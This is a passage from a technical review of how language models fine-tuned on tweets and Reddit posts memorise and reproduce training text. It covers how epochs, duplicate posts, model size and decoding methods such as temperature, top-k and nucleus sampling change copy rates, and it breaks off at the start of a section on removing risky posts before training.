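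These conversions are rough because few of the projects report a batch size. Buz and colleagues used batches of 16 titles for GPT-2, so five epochs took about 128,000 updates. Weights & Biases packed many tweets into each sequence and did not accumulate gradients, but the tutorial does not give the batch size. If each update used one sequence, four epochs over the training tweets would take between 80 and 230 updates.

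Packing also lets one post act as a prompt for the next. If the tweets stay in the same order in every epoch, each one always follows the same tweet, and the model can learn the sequence as one long text. Weights & Biases shuffled the tweets before each epoch to prevent this.

### Fewer passes over more tweets

Jones and colleagues trained for 500 steps on every corpus size, so their models made fewer passes over the data as the number of posts grew. For each corpus size, they generated 100 texts from each of the 100 authors' models. They removed texts that duplicated the author's real posts or another generated text, and then texts of fewer than five words. They report how many texts remained, so the share removed by the filters can be calculated.

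| Posts per author | Estimated epochs on tweets | Removed, tweets | Removed, blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 340 | 15.1% | 41.9% |
| 100 | 170 | 13.8% | 34.7% |
| 150 | 110 | 11.1% | 27.3% |
| 200 | 85 | 11.6% | 28.8% |
| 250 | 70 | 9.6% | 24.0% |

The epoch estimates assume one sequence per step and 30 tokens per tweet. Both shares fall as the corpus grows, except for a small rise at 200 posts. This is the closest thing in the social-media literature to a curve of copying against epochs, and the trend is as expected.

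The 15.1% is only an upper limit on the share of generated tweets that exactly matched a real tweet, because the removed texts also include repeats and very short outputs. These other two categories seem to matter, since the filters removed more of the generated blog posts, which are much longer than tweets and so should contain fewer exact copies. The number of posts and the number of passes also changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

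An exact filter misses tweets with one changed word or two tweets spliced together, which may explain why the share is as low as 15% after several hundred epochs. Other results suggest that many outputs were near-copies. Jones and colleagues measured how many edits would turn each generated text into one of the author's posts, and dropped the texts that were too similar. After this filtering, a random-forest classifier (which combines many decision trees) was much less likely to attribute the generated tweets to the author they imitated, while a classifier built on a language model lost only a little accuracy. The edit-based filter made hardly any difference for blog posts.

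They also trained the classifiers on posts that GPT-2 had never seen. The classifiers then matched the generated texts to the imitated authors less accurately, especially for tweets. The random forest's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.53 for tweets and 0.70 for blog posts. Some of the apparent similarity in style between the generated tweets and an author's own was therefore overlap with particular tweets in the training set.

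Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues report an example of partial copying after a single epoch. One set of training texts came from DBpedia, a database of short encyclopedia entries. The model wrote an entry for "Ain Dara Syria", copying the name exactly from the training data but inventing the description. A search for whole copied entries would have missed the copied name.

### Which posts a model copies first

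In each epoch, the model trains on a duplicated post once for every copy in the corpus. If 200 of a corpus's 20,000 posts are the same moderators' message, the model trains on that message 200 times in the first epoch, but only once on a post that has no duplicates.

A model does not have to overfit to repeat a message that makes up 1% of the posts. Lowering the loss means matching the frequencies in the corpus, so a model that had learned them perfectly would produce the message in about 10 of every 1,000 unprompted outputs. The message would also make up about 1% of a random held-out sample, so it raises the held-out baseline by the same amount. Copies of posts that occur only once raise the copy rate above the baseline, so they are the better sign that a run has gone on too long.

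The likeliest early copies are texts that many accounts post in the same words:

- **Retweets.** In a corpus drawn from many accounts, a popular tweet can appear once for every account that retweeted it. In a corpus from one account, a retweet may occur only once, but it is somebody else's writing. Jones and colleagues and Weights & Biases both removed retweets.
- **Copypasta.** These are jokes and rants that members paste repeatedly, often with a name changed.
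- **Bot and moderator templates.** Weekly threads, removal notices and automatic replies can occur thousands of times. Scripts for Reddit bots often let the trainer exclude titles with phrases such as "Weekly Thread", because repetitive training posts make the bot repeat them.
- **Short posts.** A short post needs a lower probability per token to come out whole, and other members are more likely to have written the same one. Many of these matches are ordinary coincidences. Weights & Biases dropped remarks such as "Cool" from the training tweets so that the model would not spend capacity on uninformative text. Jones and colleagues dropped outputs of fewer than five words because texts that short were less likely to show an author's style.

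Wald and Pfahler's results for r/WallStreetBets, a subreddit about share trading, may reflect template comments in the training data. They prompted the model about social groups, but nearly every answer contained abusive language or was about banning a user from Reddit. Template comments about bans, posted by members or by moderators' tools, would explain the answers about bans. Wald and Pfahler did not check whether the answers matched training comments, so the model may only have learned to write about a common topic.

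A trainer can create duplicates while preparing the corpus. Wald and Pfahler joined each comment to the post it answered. If a post has 500 comments and the corpus includes a pair for each, the post's text occurs 500 times per epoch, cut off at the length limit, while each comment occurs once. Huang collected titles from several of Reddit's ranked lists, such as "top" and "controversial", and the same title can appear on more than one list. Removing exact duplicates would remove the repeated titles but not the repeated posts, because each copy of a post is paired with a different comment.

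Near-duplicates are harder to count in posts than in longer text. A common method, which Borkar and colleagues also used, lists every run of five tokens in two texts and divides the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs in either. They treated two sequences as near-duplicates if the result, the Jaccard similarity, was at least 0.8. Changing one token in the middle of a text of n tokens breaks five runs, so the similarity becomes

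(n − 9) ÷ (n + 1)

If one token in the middle of a 128-token text changes, the Jaccard similarity between the two versions' sets of 5-token sequences is 0.92, so a search with a threshold of 0.8 counts them as near-duplicates. For a 30-token post the similarity is 0.68, so the two versions don't count as near-duplicates. A text needs at least 49 tokens to reach 0.8 after such a change. The search would therefore treat most copies of a joke with a changed name as separate posts, and the corpus would look less repetitive than it is. Lowering the threshold or replacing every username with a placeholder finds more of these copies.

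### Memorisation after one pass over a million sequences

The one-epoch experiments by Borkar and colleagues show how much repetition within the corpus matters. They took a million sequences of 128 tokens from each of six sources. They accumulated 32 batches of 32 sequences per update, so an epoch took at most about 1,000 updates. They counted a sequence as memorised if it passed a prefix test with a 50-token opening and a 50-token ending. Their main analysis excluded sequences that the base model could already complete.

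| Source | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.034% | 0.048% |
| Books | 0.053% | 0.061% | 0.16% |
| Mathematics pages | 0.31% | 0.82% | 0.69% |
| Code | 2.56% | 3.97% | 3.23% |
| Chat logs | 4.09% | 4.60% | 6.12% |
| Emails | 4.59% | 2.94% | 4.11% |

Pythia's copy rate was about 300 times higher on emails than on web pages, with the same model, number of sequences and number of passes. Corpus size and number of epochs alone therefore don't predict the copy rate well. The rate for a given source was very stable across random seeds, at least for code, where three Qwen runs averaged 3.71% with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points.

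Chat logs (from WildChat) and emails (from the energy company Enron) are the two sources in which people write to somebody, and most of what the models memorised from them was repeated text. Memorised sequences often had near-duplicates, while almost all the others were unique. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise, and scored it by how often it ranked a random memorised sequence above a random unmemorised one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On chat logs, a classifier given only a sequence's number of duplicates and how well it compressed scored 0.95 to 0.96 for all three models. For Pythia, a classifier that used the base model's loss scored 0.79.

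Removing duplicates from the analysis also lowered the rate. Qwen memorised 4.6% of all chat sequences, counting only exact matches. When Borkar and colleagues excluded exact and near-duplicates from the sequences they tested, the rate was 1.9%, even though they also counted near-verbatim completions. Including those completions gives about three times as many memorised sequences as exact matching alone. The exact-match rate among the remaining chat sequences must therefore have been roughly 0.6%, so duplicates accounted for most of the memorised chat.

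The models memorised the kind of text that forums and subreddits also contain. They memorised cookie notices from web pages and the copyright notice that Project Gutenberg puts at the front of its free books. The mathematics pages included posts from GMAT Club, a forum for people preparing for a business-school entrance test, and the models memorised an automatic message thanking members for using the site's timer.

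### Four ways a sequence becomes memorised

Borkar and colleagues also used their single-step test to sort the sequences into four groups. They put sequences with a starting loss below 0.1 in one group, because the base model could already nearly reproduce many of them. They compared each remaining sequence with others that had a similar starting loss, and labelled it "fast" if its loss fell more than the loss of three-quarters of them, "slow" if it fell less than the loss of three-quarters of them, and "moderate" otherwise.

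The table shows the range across the three models. The last column is for Pythia on chat logs. It gives the median number of times that eight-token phrases occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, both for phrases from memorised sequences and for phrases from otherwise similar unmemorised ones.

| Group | Share of memorised code | Share of memorised chat | Phrase repeats in chat, memorised and unmemorised |
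|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting loss | 11–25% | 4–11% | 750 and 265 |
| Fast | 42–53% | 25–28% | 4,500 and 106 |
| Moderate | 23–31% | 38–45% | 5,100 and 105 |
| Slow | 5–10% | 21–26% | 5,600 and 84 |

By definition, about a quarter of ordinary sequences are fast, half are moderate and a quarter are slow. Memorised chat sequences divide in nearly the same proportions, so how quickly the base model learns a chat sequence barely predicts whether the fine-tuned model will memorise it. Repetition predicts it much better. Memorised sequences in the slow group had about 67 times as many repeated phrases as similar sequences that the model did not memorise.

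Overlap with the pretraining data helps explain how quickly a model memorises different phrases. Borkar and colleagues could check this only for Pythia, whose training corpus is public. For chat logs, phrases in the low-loss group occurred a median of 7,200 times in that corpus, compared with 16 for the fast group and 8 for the slow one. In a subreddit, an old copypasta that has spread across the web would probably belong to the low-loss group and a new in-joke to the slow group, though the model can still memorise the in-joke if enough members paste it.

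The effect of repetition on memorisation depends on the length of the repeated text. Among emails, the sequences that Pythia did not memorise shared more eight-token phrases with the rest of the corpus than the memorised ones did, because headers and disclaimers run through the whole collection. When Borkar and colleagues counted 32-token phrases instead, the memorised sequences had more repeats. Thousands of r/AskReddit titles that open with the same few words therefore pose less risk than a smaller number of posts that share most of their text.

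These sequences are longer than most posts, and the test requires 100 tokens, so no single tweet would qualify. Later epochs would also show the model every sequence again, so the study shows only which text a model memorises early in training. Removing the riskiest sequences before training reduces this early memorisation.

### Larger models memorise more

To measure the effect of size, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same data with the same settings. They found that the memorisation rate follows a power law,

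memorisation rate ∝ Nᵇ

where N is the number of parameters. An exponent b of 1 would mean that doubling the size doubles the rate. The fitted values were 0.39 for chat logs, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web pages, so memorisation grows more slowly than the model.

The largest model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest. The fitted exponents imply that its rate is about 28^0.39 = 3.7 times the smallest model's on chat, 4.2 times on code and 16 times on web pages. These estimates are imprecise because there are only five model sizes. The 95% interval for the chat exponent is 0.15 to 0.63, which corresponds to anything from a 1.6-fold to an 8-fold increase.

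The rates behind the curve show more than the exponent. Borkar and colleagues plot them without listing them, but their results for the classifier make it possible to work them out. Suppose it flags the riskiest 1% of sequences. If precision is the share of flagged sequences that the model memorised, and recall is the share of all memorised sequences that the classifier flagged, then

memorisation rate = 1% × precision ÷ recall

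For the 14-billion-parameter model on chat logs, precision was 72.0% and recall 4.7%, which gives 15.3%. The web figures below use the riskiest 0.1% instead, where rounding affects the result less. They all come from a second sample of a million sequences, so they differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

| Qwen-2.5 model | Chat logs | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4.2% | 0.010% |
| 1.5B | 4.6% | 0.026% |
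| 3B | 5.9% | 0.048% |
| 7B | 10.2% | 0.087% |
| 14B | 15.3% | 0.18% |

On chat logs, the rate rose 1.4-fold between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, although the fitted law predicts a doubling. Between 3 and 14 billion, it rose 2.6-fold, while the law predicts 1.8-fold. Most social-media projects use models at the lower end, where model size matters less for chat-like text than the exponent suggests. The two largest models had a single run each, so their rates are less certain.

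Model family can matter as much as a large change in size. Llama-3.2 1B memorised 6.1% of the chat sequences and Pythia 1.4B 4.1%, a difference about as large as that between Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B. Llama had the highest rate on chat of the three families in that comparison, although its model was the smallest.

A larger model memorises most of the sequences that a smaller one does, and others as well. The 14-billion-parameter model memorised between 93% and 95% of the sequences that the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model memorised. This suggests that a run with a small model, which takes less compute, can find some of the posts that a larger model will copy but will miss many others.

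Training a small model to imitate a large one does not prevent memorisation. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same code to match its predictions. The small model memorised 3.70% of the sequences, compared with 3.72% when they fine-tuned it directly.

Only Buz and colleagues compared model sizes on Reddit posts. Their GPT-Neo has 7.6 times as many parameters as their GPT-2 and produced 12 times as many duplicates. If size explained the whole gap, the exponent would be about 1.2, well above the values for Qwen. However, the models also differed in pretraining data, learning rate, batch size and training algorithm, and it is unclear what counted as a duplicate, so size may explain only part of the gap.

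Model size may matter less in long runs. In the eight-epoch experiments by Slack and Al Moubayed, the larger Llama 3 had almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one but memorised only 1.4 times as many samples, which corresponds to memorisation growing with parameter count to the power of about 0.16. Eight passes over at most 5,000 samples may give the smaller model enough exposure to memorise much of what the larger one does.

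## How the decoding method changes the copy rate

The decoding method doesn't change the model, but it can determine whether the model reproduces the same memorised post word for word almost every time or almost never.

In an invented example, a model has memorised a 30-token reply, and the comment in the prompt identifies that reply. At every position the right token has a probability of 0.9, and ten other tokens have 0.01 each. The chance of producing the whole reply is the product of its 30 token probabilities, so it depends on how each decoding method changes the 0.9.

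### The methods, applied to one stored post

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In this example, that token is always the next one in the reply, so the program reproduces the reply every time.

At each step, beam search extends every partial text it has kept with every possible next token, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and keeps the B most probable results, where B is the beam width. With B = 1 it is the same as greedy decoding. Beam search also reproduces the reply every time, because the reply has a total probability of 0.042 and any text that departs from it has a probability of at most 0.01.

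Temperature changes the probabilities before the program draws a token at random. The network gives each token a raw score y, called a logit, and the program divides the scores by the temperature T when it converts them into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(y ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(y ÷ T) over all tokens)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1 ÷ T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged and is often called plain sampling. Suppose a memorised reply is 30 tokens long, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and ten other tokens 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.7, the 0.9 becomes 0.860 and each 0.01 becomes 0.0014. After rescaling, the right token has a probability of 0.984, so the chance of copying the whole reply is 0.984³⁰, or 62%. At a temperature of 1.3, the right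 token's probability falls to 0.761 and the chance of copying the whole reply falls to 0.03%.

Top-k sampling sets the probability of every token outside the k most probable to zero and rescales the rest:

P(token) = p ÷ (sum of the k largest probabilities)

The example has only eleven possible tokens, so the common setting of k = 40 changes nothing. With k = 5, the right token's probability rises to 0.9 ÷ 0.94, or 0.957.

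Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, and rescales in the same way:

P(token) = p ÷ (sum of the probabilities in the set)

Suppose a model gives the right next token of a memorised text a probability of 0.9. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. If the total is 0.95, and the set contains the right token and five others with a combined probability of 0.05, the right token is chosen with probability 0.9 ÷ 0.95 = 0.947. If the total is 0.9, the set contains only the right token, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding.

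| Decoding method | Right token's probability | Chance of the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.761 | 0.03% |
| Temperature 1 (plain sampling) | 0.9 | 4% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.9 | 4% |
| Nucleus 0.95 | 0.947 | 20% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 0.957 | 27% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.984 | 62% |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 1 | 100% |
| Greedy decoding or beam search | 1 | 100% |

The result for nucleus 0.9 assumes that the total probability only has to reach the threshold. Some programs require it to exceed the threshold, so they would keep a second token here, and the chance would be 72%.

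Programs usually apply the temperature before they cut off unlikely tokens, so the two settings interact. At a temperature of 1.3, the right token has a probability of 0.761, which no longer fills a nucleus of 0.9. The nucleus then includes six other tokens, and the chance of copying the whole reply drops from 100% to 0.6%. Readers can therefore learn little about copying from a nucleus setting unless they also know the temperature.

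In 2022 tests on GPT-Neo models, Carlini and colleagues found that beam search with a width of 100 extracted only slightly more training text than greedy decoding, by just under 2 percentage points on average and 5.6 points at most.

### Why a larger nucleus barely reduced copying

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) tested whether the randomness of nucleus sampling can stop a model from reproducing memorised text. They took about 500,000 pages from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data that includes text from Reddit. They controlled the number of duplicates by making 280 of the pages appear twice, another 280 three times, and so on up to 30 times.

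They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 350 million parameters for one epoch. They updated only the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, because earlier research had found that those layers were the most prone to memorisation. Validation loss fell throughout the run. For the test, they gave each model the first 150 tokens of a duplicated page and counted the page as memorised if the model reproduced the rest exactly.

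| Copies in the corpus | 125M, greedy | 125M, nucleus 0.8 | 350M, greedy | 350M, nucleus 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 15 | 10% | 4% | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 69% | 37% | 75% | 59% |
| 25 | 97% | 78% | 93% | 84% |
| 30 | 99% | 93% | 99% | 95% |

A nucleus of 0.2 or 0.4 gave copy rates within two percentage points of those from greedy decoding. The largest nucleus tested, 0.8, reduced copying a good deal for pages with 15 to 20 copies but very little for pages with 30.

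In the stored reply, the right token has a probability of 0.9 at every position. It therefore fills any nucleus up to 0.9 by itself, so all four settings in the study would reproduce the reply every time. Borec and colleagues saw the same effect in the token probabilities for four individual pages. The more often a page had occurred in training, the more often a single token's probability exceeded the threshold, leaving only that token available.

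Nucleus sampling can interrupt a copy only where the model is less certain of the next token. If the right token has a probability of 0.6 at one position, the chance of sampling it with a nucleus of 0.8 is at most 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%. One such position per page would be enough to explain the smaller model's fall from 97% to 78% at 25 copies.

The study didn't test plain sampling or nucleus sizes of 0.9 and 0.95, which are widely used. The "unreasonable ineffectiveness" therefore applies to nuclei of up to 0.8 and may not extend to larger ones. In the invented example, the chance falls from 100% to 20% between 0.9 and 0.95. The pages were also much longer than posts. A short post has fewer uncertain positions where sampling could depart from the original text, so a nucleus of a given size should do less to prevent copying.

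### Near-copies under sampling

Borec and colleagues also scored the outputs that failed the exact test against the real continuations. They used BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were 0 to 0.02 for pages that occurred once, 0.24 to 0.28 for pages with ten copies, and 0.34 to 0.44 for pages with 20 copies. The smaller model never reproduced the pages with ten copies exactly. The researchers call this "soft memorization", in which the model alternates between stored and new wording.

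The nucleus setting made almost no difference to the scores for pages with ten copies. At 30 copies the smaller model's scores reached 0.84, but this figure may be based on only about 3 to 20 of the 280 pages, because the model reproduced 93% to 99% of them exactly, which left only the others to score.

Near-copies can far outnumber exact ones. Suppose a model reciting the 30-token reply picks a wrong token and then returns to the stored text with the same probabilities as before. Under plain sampling, it would still produce the exact reply 4% of the time, but it would produce the reply with at most two changed tokens 41% of the time. A rule that counts only whole-post matches would miss nine-tenths of this copying.

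After a wrong token, real models often continue with different text instead of returning to the training text, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) compared the probability that Llama and OPT models would complete a four-token name from their training data exactly with the probability that they would get one token wrong. With top-k sampling (k = 10) and nucleus sampling (0.6), the version with an error was more likely for only 9% to 13% of names. With plain sampling, it was more likely for at least 36% of names in one dataset and 52% in the other.

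Four tokens leave little room to return to the original text after a deviation, so these figures probably understate near-copying in a 30-token post. They also suggest that cutting off unlikely tokens makes a model more likely to either copy a text exactly or not copy it at all, while plain sampling produces more copies with small changes.

### Epochs and decoding together

With more epochs, the right token's probability rises and the decoding method matters less. The next table repeats the calculation for the 30-token reply at different stages of training, with the other ten tokens always sharing the remaining probability equally.

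| Right token's probability | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 1 | Nucleus 0.95 | Nucleus 0.9 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 190 million | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.03% | 4% | 20% | 100% | 62% |
| 0.99 | 23% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 78% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

When each token in the reply has a probability of 0.8, the reply is about 200,000 times as likely at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1.3. When each token has a probability of 0.99, the ratio is about four. Lowering the temperature can also have the same effect as extra training. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with a probability of 0.7 is drawn as often as one that training has raised to 0.9 is under plain sampling.

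Greedy decoding would give 100% in every row, but only because the right token is the most likely one from the start in this example. Early in a real training run, another token is more likely at some positions, so greedy decoding doesn't reproduce the post either. This is why Borec and colleagues' smaller model showed no copying under any setting at ten copies. The decoding method made the most difference in the middle, while memorisation was rising steeply.

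The duplicate pages in that experiment are a rough substitute for epochs, since both add exposures. But only 8,120 of the half-million pages had duplicates, while in a twenty-epoch run the model sees every post at least twenty times, and the posts compete with one another throughout.

No study appears to have varied the number of epochs and the decoding method together on the same fine-tuned model. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, where they varied each separately. They fine-tuned T5-base, a 220-million-parameter Google model, on tasks that included answering patients' questions as a doctor. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each training input and used plagiarism-detection software to search its output for matches with the rest of the training inputs.

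For the medical dialogues, the share of outputs with a match was 1.6% after one epoch, 3.3% after three, 6.2% after five and 8.3% after ten. On a single version of the model, the share was 8.3% with greedy decoding, 7.3% with nucleus 0.8, 5.8% with top-k at k = 40, and 3.7% with plain sampling. Switching from greedy decoding to plain sampling therefore reduced the share about as much as stopping at three epochs instead of ten.

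Nearly all of those matches were reworded passages, and only 0.02% of the greedy outputs were exact copies. A second task, summarising news, produced more exact copies. The share was 4.2% with greedy decoding and again almost the same with nucleus 0.8, at 4.1%, but it fell to 2.5% with top-k and 1.3% with plain sampling. Before fine-tuning, the model already produced exact matches for 3.6% of the news articles, so the decoding methods probably affected mostly copying from pretraining.

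Sampling reduced matches only where greedy decoding produced many. For film reviews, which the model had learned to label as positive or negative, the model produced slightly more matches with top-k and nucleus sampling (1.0% and 1.1%) than with greedy decoding (0.8%).

### Decoding without a prompt

In the invented example, the prompt already identifies the reply. When a bot starts a thread, its prompt is only a marker for a new post, so the decoding method also affects which post the model begins.

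Greedy decoding can't give a useful copy rate, because it writes the same post every time from a given prompt. The rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that post is in the corpus. Low temperatures and low top-p values also reduce variety, but less severely. They favour the most common openings, so more outputs begin like a template or a much-repeated joke. They can also make a rare post less likely to appear, even if the model would complete it perfectly once it had started.

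Early evidence from unprompted text mostly points in the expected direction. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2023) compared 10,000 GPT-2 texts per decoding method, each generated from only the marker that separates documents. It counted verbatim copying only when a text shared at least 256 characters with a training document. The rate was 0.47% with plain sampling, 0.65% with top-k (k = 40) and 0.70% with nucleus sampling.

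Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 200,000 scientific articles about the coronavirus. The copy rate was 0.43% with plain sampling, 0.46% with top-k and 0.72% with nucleus sampling. The rates for reworded passages differed much more between methods, at 0.9%, 5.5% and 3.9% respectively. Lee and colleagues suggest that cutting off unlikely tokens makes the model more likely to choose a memorised one.

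The pattern did not hold for every model. A GPT-2 fine-tuned on patent claims reworded its training text in 0.32% of outputs with plain sampling and in no more than 0.03% with the other two methods. The coronavirus articles resembled one another more than twice as much as the patents did, so narrowing the choice of next word may have led the coronavirus model back to passages that many articles shared. Subreddits full of repeated formats would be closer to the coronavirus articles, though nobody seems to have compared the decoding methods on posts. The 256-character minimum is nearly the length limit of a standard tweet, so applying the same rule to a Twitter bot would detect almost no copying.

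### Many outputs from the same model

Sampling lowers the chance that any one output is a copy, but a bot produces many outputs, and the chance that a text appears at least once in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, rises with each one. Under plain sampling, the stored reply has a 4.2% chance of appearing per attempt (p), so the chance of at least one copy is about even after 16 attempts and about 99% after 100. At a temperature of 1.3, an even chance takes about 2,500 attempts. The copy rate under plain sampling stays at about 4% however many outputs the bot writes. That rate matters most to a researcher analysing generated posts, while a member who never wanted a particular post to reappear cares more about whether it appears at all.

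*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* turns the formula into a test. A text counts as extractable if its chance of appearing within n attempts is at least some chosen level, and rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts required:

n ≥ log(1 − chosen chance) ÷ log(1 − p)

The program can find p without generating any text. It runs the model once over the training text, adjusts the token probabilities for the decoding method, and multiplies together those of the correct tokens.

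The researchers applied this to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, using top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the 50-token endings. Sampling needed more than 17 attempts per passage to have at least an even chance of reproducing as many. With unlimited attempts, it could have reproduced at most 9%, because top-k sampling can never produce an ending that contains a token outside the 40 most likely at that point, but will eventually produce any other ending. For Pythia 12B, the greedy rate was 3.1% and the sampling limit was 16%.

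One greedy output can also rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo reproduced more under sampling, for any number of attempts. A bot's owner who compares models with greedy decoding but runs the bot with sampling could therefore choose the model that copies more.

A model might produce a text by luck given enough attempts, so the researchers repeated the test on emails from a collection that was not in Pythia's training data. Even when the test required only a 10% chance of producing an email in a very large number of attempts, the rate stayed under 1%, compared with more than 5% for the training emails.

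Tiwari and Suh found the same crossover in a wider comparison. Random methods needed between 3 and 81 attempts per text to overtake greedy decoding, depending on the method and the dataset. After 30 attempts, a random method had leaked up to 2.14 times the leakage found with the usual single-attempt measure.

### Adding up the near-copies

The same calculation is much harder for near-copies, because a program has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable variant. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token ending has more than a trillion variants with at most two changed tokens. Estimating the total by generating outputs and counting near-copies is also slow. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 outputs per passage.

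The method uses beam search to find the few variants that carry most of the probability:

1. Start from the prompt and keep up to 20 partial continuations.
2. For each one, take the 40 most probable next tokens and rescale their probabilities, exactly as top-k sampling would.
3. Keep the 20 most probable results and repeat until the last token, where all 800 candidates remain.
4. Discard every candidate that differs from the training text by more than five token edits, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

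The total is a lower bound because the search can miss variants but never counts false ones. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 outputs. A faster version drops a continuation as soon as it can no longer finish within five edits of the training text.

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Under sampling, they counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001.

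| What counts as a match | One greedy output | Top-k sampling, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ending | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Ending with up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The usual test, for exact copies under greedy decoding, found less than a quarter of what the broadest test found. For *The Great Gatsby*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had 1,606 passages that passed only when near-copies counted, and top-k sampling could never have produced 1,289 of them exactly. Many of these near-copies differed only trivially, such as by a space after a dash, so a program that normalises spacing and punctuation before matching would catch them without beam search.

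The method works best when a few variants have most of the probability, which may not be true of every stored post. In the invented example, near-copies with at most two changed tokens have a total probability of 41%. The exact reply accounts for only 4 percentage points of that, and the rest is spread over nearly 44,000 variants. A beam of 20 would find only about 6%.

### What high temperature costs

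A higher temperature makes copying less likely, but it does so by making every unlikely token more likely, including those that make no sense. In another invented example, 50 sensible next words share 95% of the probability, and the other 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary have a millionth each, or 5% in total. At a temperature of 0.7, the 50,000 share less than 0.1%. At 1.3 they share 34%, so a 30-token post would contain about ten tokens that don't belong.

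Nucleus sampling at 0.95 removes all 50,000 of these tokens, which improves the text. In the middle of a memorised post, however, it also removes some of the tokens that would have led the model away from the post, so the model copies more.

Recent tests show that raising the temperature can greatly reduce accuracy, although none used social-media posts. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares thirteen open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 under plain sampling, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points, and the other seven lost at most 10. Hermes-3, which shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B but had different training afterwards, lost half as much accuracy as Llama. Fine-tuning on posts could therefore change how high a temperature a model tolerates, so the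 base model's limit is an unreliable guide to the fine-tuned model's. Accuracy on test questions is also only a rough guide to whether a tweet makes sense.

At a temperature of 2, top-k and nucleus sampling may no longer help, because the flattened probabilities let through many poor tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested this on software agents, which use a model to work through a task step by step. At that temperature, agents built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 fixed none of the bugs in a standard set with either method. They fixed 46% to 62% with top-nσ, a newer rule that cuts off tokens according to how far their logits fall below the highest one. The study did not measure copying, which top-nσ could make more likely because it keeps so few tokens.

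Greedy decoding often leads to looping, which can hide memorisation from a prefix test. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open multilingual models, reports this problem in a test of a training method meant to prevent copying. The test gave the 70-billion-parameter model 500 tokens of a book and compared the next 500 with the original. Greedy outputs tended to become repetitive, which would have made them differ from the book whether or not the model had memorised it. A second test used nucleus sampling at 0.9, where about half the words in each output were distinct, and also found no sign of memorisation.

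## Ways to reduce copying and what they cost

A trainer can reduce copying by changing the training data, the training run, the finished model or its outputs. Most tests of these methods used text other than tweets or Reddit posts, and none measured how well the model still imitated a community.

### Removing posts before training

Removing duplicate posts is the way to reduce copying that has the fewest drawbacks. If a joke appears in five posts, the model then sees it 10 times over ten epochs instead of 50. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 for ten epochs on scientific papers published after its release, with up to 20 copies of each paper in a corpus of constant total size. Outputs almost identical in meaning to a training text began to appear at five copies, or 50 exposures. At 20 copies, plagiarism-detection software classed more than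 half of the outputs as reworded training text. The corpora with more copies also contained fewer different papers, which probably made the effect larger.

Removing duplicates does little for posts that occur once, because every further epoch repeats them. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, point out the same conflict in pretraining, where developers remove duplicates and then train for extra epochs on the sources they trust. Also, if members really post the same catchphrase every day, a bot trained on one copy will use it too rarely. Keeping two or three copies is a reasonable compromise.

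Borkar and colleagues went further and removed the sequences that their classifier predicted the model would memorise. They trained the classifier on one earlier fine-tuning run. It scores new text using only the base model, based on how well the text compresses, how surprising it is, and its result on the single-step test. They ranked a million sequences this way, removed the riskiest 1%, 5% or 10%, and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B for one epoch on the rest. The table gives the share of sequences memorised.

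| Text | Nothing removed | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 1% removed | Riskiest 5% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
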